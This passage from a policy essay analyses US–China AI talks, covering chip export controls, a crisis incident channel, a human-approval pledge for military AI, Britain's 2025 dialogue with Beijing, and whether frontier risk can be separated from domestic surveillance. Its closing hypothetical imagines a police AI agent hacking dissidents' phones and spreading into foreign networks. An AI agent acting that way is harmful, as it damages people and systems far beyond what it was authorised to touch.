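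No published text includes a penalty for any of these breaches, so the main consequence would be that the other side also stops cooperating. That may be enough for the incident channel, where a government gains little by cheating. It is less reassuring for the military promise, because removing human approval in the middle of a war could greatly benefit a commander who believes that machines react faster than people, and that is when he would worry least about a diplomatic complaint.

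### Chip controls

China's domestic uses of AI have hardly featured in these talks, but American chip controls have caused friction from the start. China objected to them in Geneva, and the two governments were still quarrelling over them when their leaders met in Shenzhen, as Ng (2026) describes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, the kind of step Xiao had asked governments to avoid just before a dialogue. The new rules also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power.

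The meeting went ahead anyway. Beijing evidently wanted the tariff cuts, the truce or the summit itself enough to put up with new restrictions. So chip controls haven't stopped the two governments from talking, but they probably limit what the talks can achieve. If China accepted a cap on training while short of chips, it would risk making its disadvantage permanent. If the United States relaxed the controls first, it would give up part of the lead Trump says he wants to preserve.

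The controls also affect how easily foreigners could check a training limit. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, is the best that China can buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies have ordered few of them while they try to develop their own. An American supplier knows roughly how many chips it has sold to China, but not how many Huawei has made for Chinese customers. Rented computers in another country are even easier to monitor, because their owner can see who the customer is and how much computing they use. As the United States closes off both sources, Chinese developers will do more of their work on Chinese chips in China, where it is hardest for foreigners to monitor.

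That would lower p, the chance of catching a breach in time. But a country with fewer good chips can't train as large a model in secret, which lowers g, the gain from cheating. For the next few years the shortage probably matters more. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making chips, though he has an interest in saying that the controls work. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect more restrictions to speed up China's efforts to make its own. If they are right, the United States will eventually lose its records and still fail to keep China short of chips.

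Washington could also relax the controls as a reward for keeping an agreement. A promise of chips that Washington could later withdraw would raise L in the compliance condition, much as tariffs would. But a government that has already received 100,000 chips can break the agreement and keep using them, so only the prospect of losing future deliveries would deter it. Bessent shows no sign of offering such a trade, and he insists that the promise on military decisions has nothing to do with competition.

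### Britain's dialogue with China

Britain held its own first official AI dialogue with China in Beijing on 20 May 2025. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department and a director from the British Foreign Office led the delegations, according to AI Safety in China (2025). The CAC took part in these talks too. In the Chinese account, the two sides supported the "healthy, safe, and orderly development" of AI, help for developing countries and further exchanges. Britain had not published its own account when the newsletter appeared shortly afterwards, so outsiders couldn't tell whether its officials had raised frontier risks or human rights.

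The British talks are a useful comparison because Britain doesn't decide whether China can buy Nvidia's chips and isn't competing with it for the lead in AI. If chip controls and rivalry were the only obstacles, Britain should have found it easier than the United States to get a firm commitment, but it seems to have got less. However, Britain also has much less to offer, since a limit on training would mean little to Beijing unless it covered the American companies. The British talks weren't free of disputes over national security either. A few days earlier, the Chinese ambassador in London had complained that some people in Britain were stretching the idea too far.

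Neither set of talks gives human rights groups much reason to think that private discussions include their concerns. A government can raise repression in private and omit it from its public statement, but Britain's silence makes it impossible to know whether that happened.

### Separate in practice

In 2026 the American government has treated frontier risk and domestic control as separate matters, at least in public. This is not evidence that they are separate, because Washington may have left surveillance out of the talks for reasons unrelated to the separability thesis. Trade officials were in charge, and the Trump administration may care less about human rights in China than Biden's did. The omission would be relevant to the thesis only if Washington left surveillance out because it thinks surveillance has no bearing on compliance.

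The commitments also require too little to show who is right. In the earlier example, joining the incident channel made sense even if the chance of compliance was only 0.1. Someone who thought that Chinese censorship cut this chance from 0.6 to 0.3 should still support the channel, and so should someone who believed in separability. Its existence is therefore not evidence for either view.

Trump's reluctance is enough to explain why there is no training limit. He wants the United States to stay ahead, and he told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that might stifle AI. He would presumably have said the same if China were not a surveillance state. Supporters of linkage could argue that the promises are light because nobody trusts a surveillance state to keep heavier ones. This is possible, and distrust of Beijing may also explain why so few people in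 Washington are pressing Trump to change his mind.

The exchange of testing practices could be a harder test of separability than anything so far. If American experts asked to see how a Chinese company tests for weapons knowledge, Chinese officials would have to separate those tests from the CAC's political ones or show both. Separating them without much trouble would be evidence for separability. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since the companies also have trade secrets to protect.

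The incident channel could face such a test without any new agreement. If a Chinese police bureau used an AI agent to break into dissidents' phones and the agent spread into foreign networks, Beijing could warn Washington promptly only by admitting how the police had used it. An American president would face the same choice if the agent belonged to the National Security Agency.
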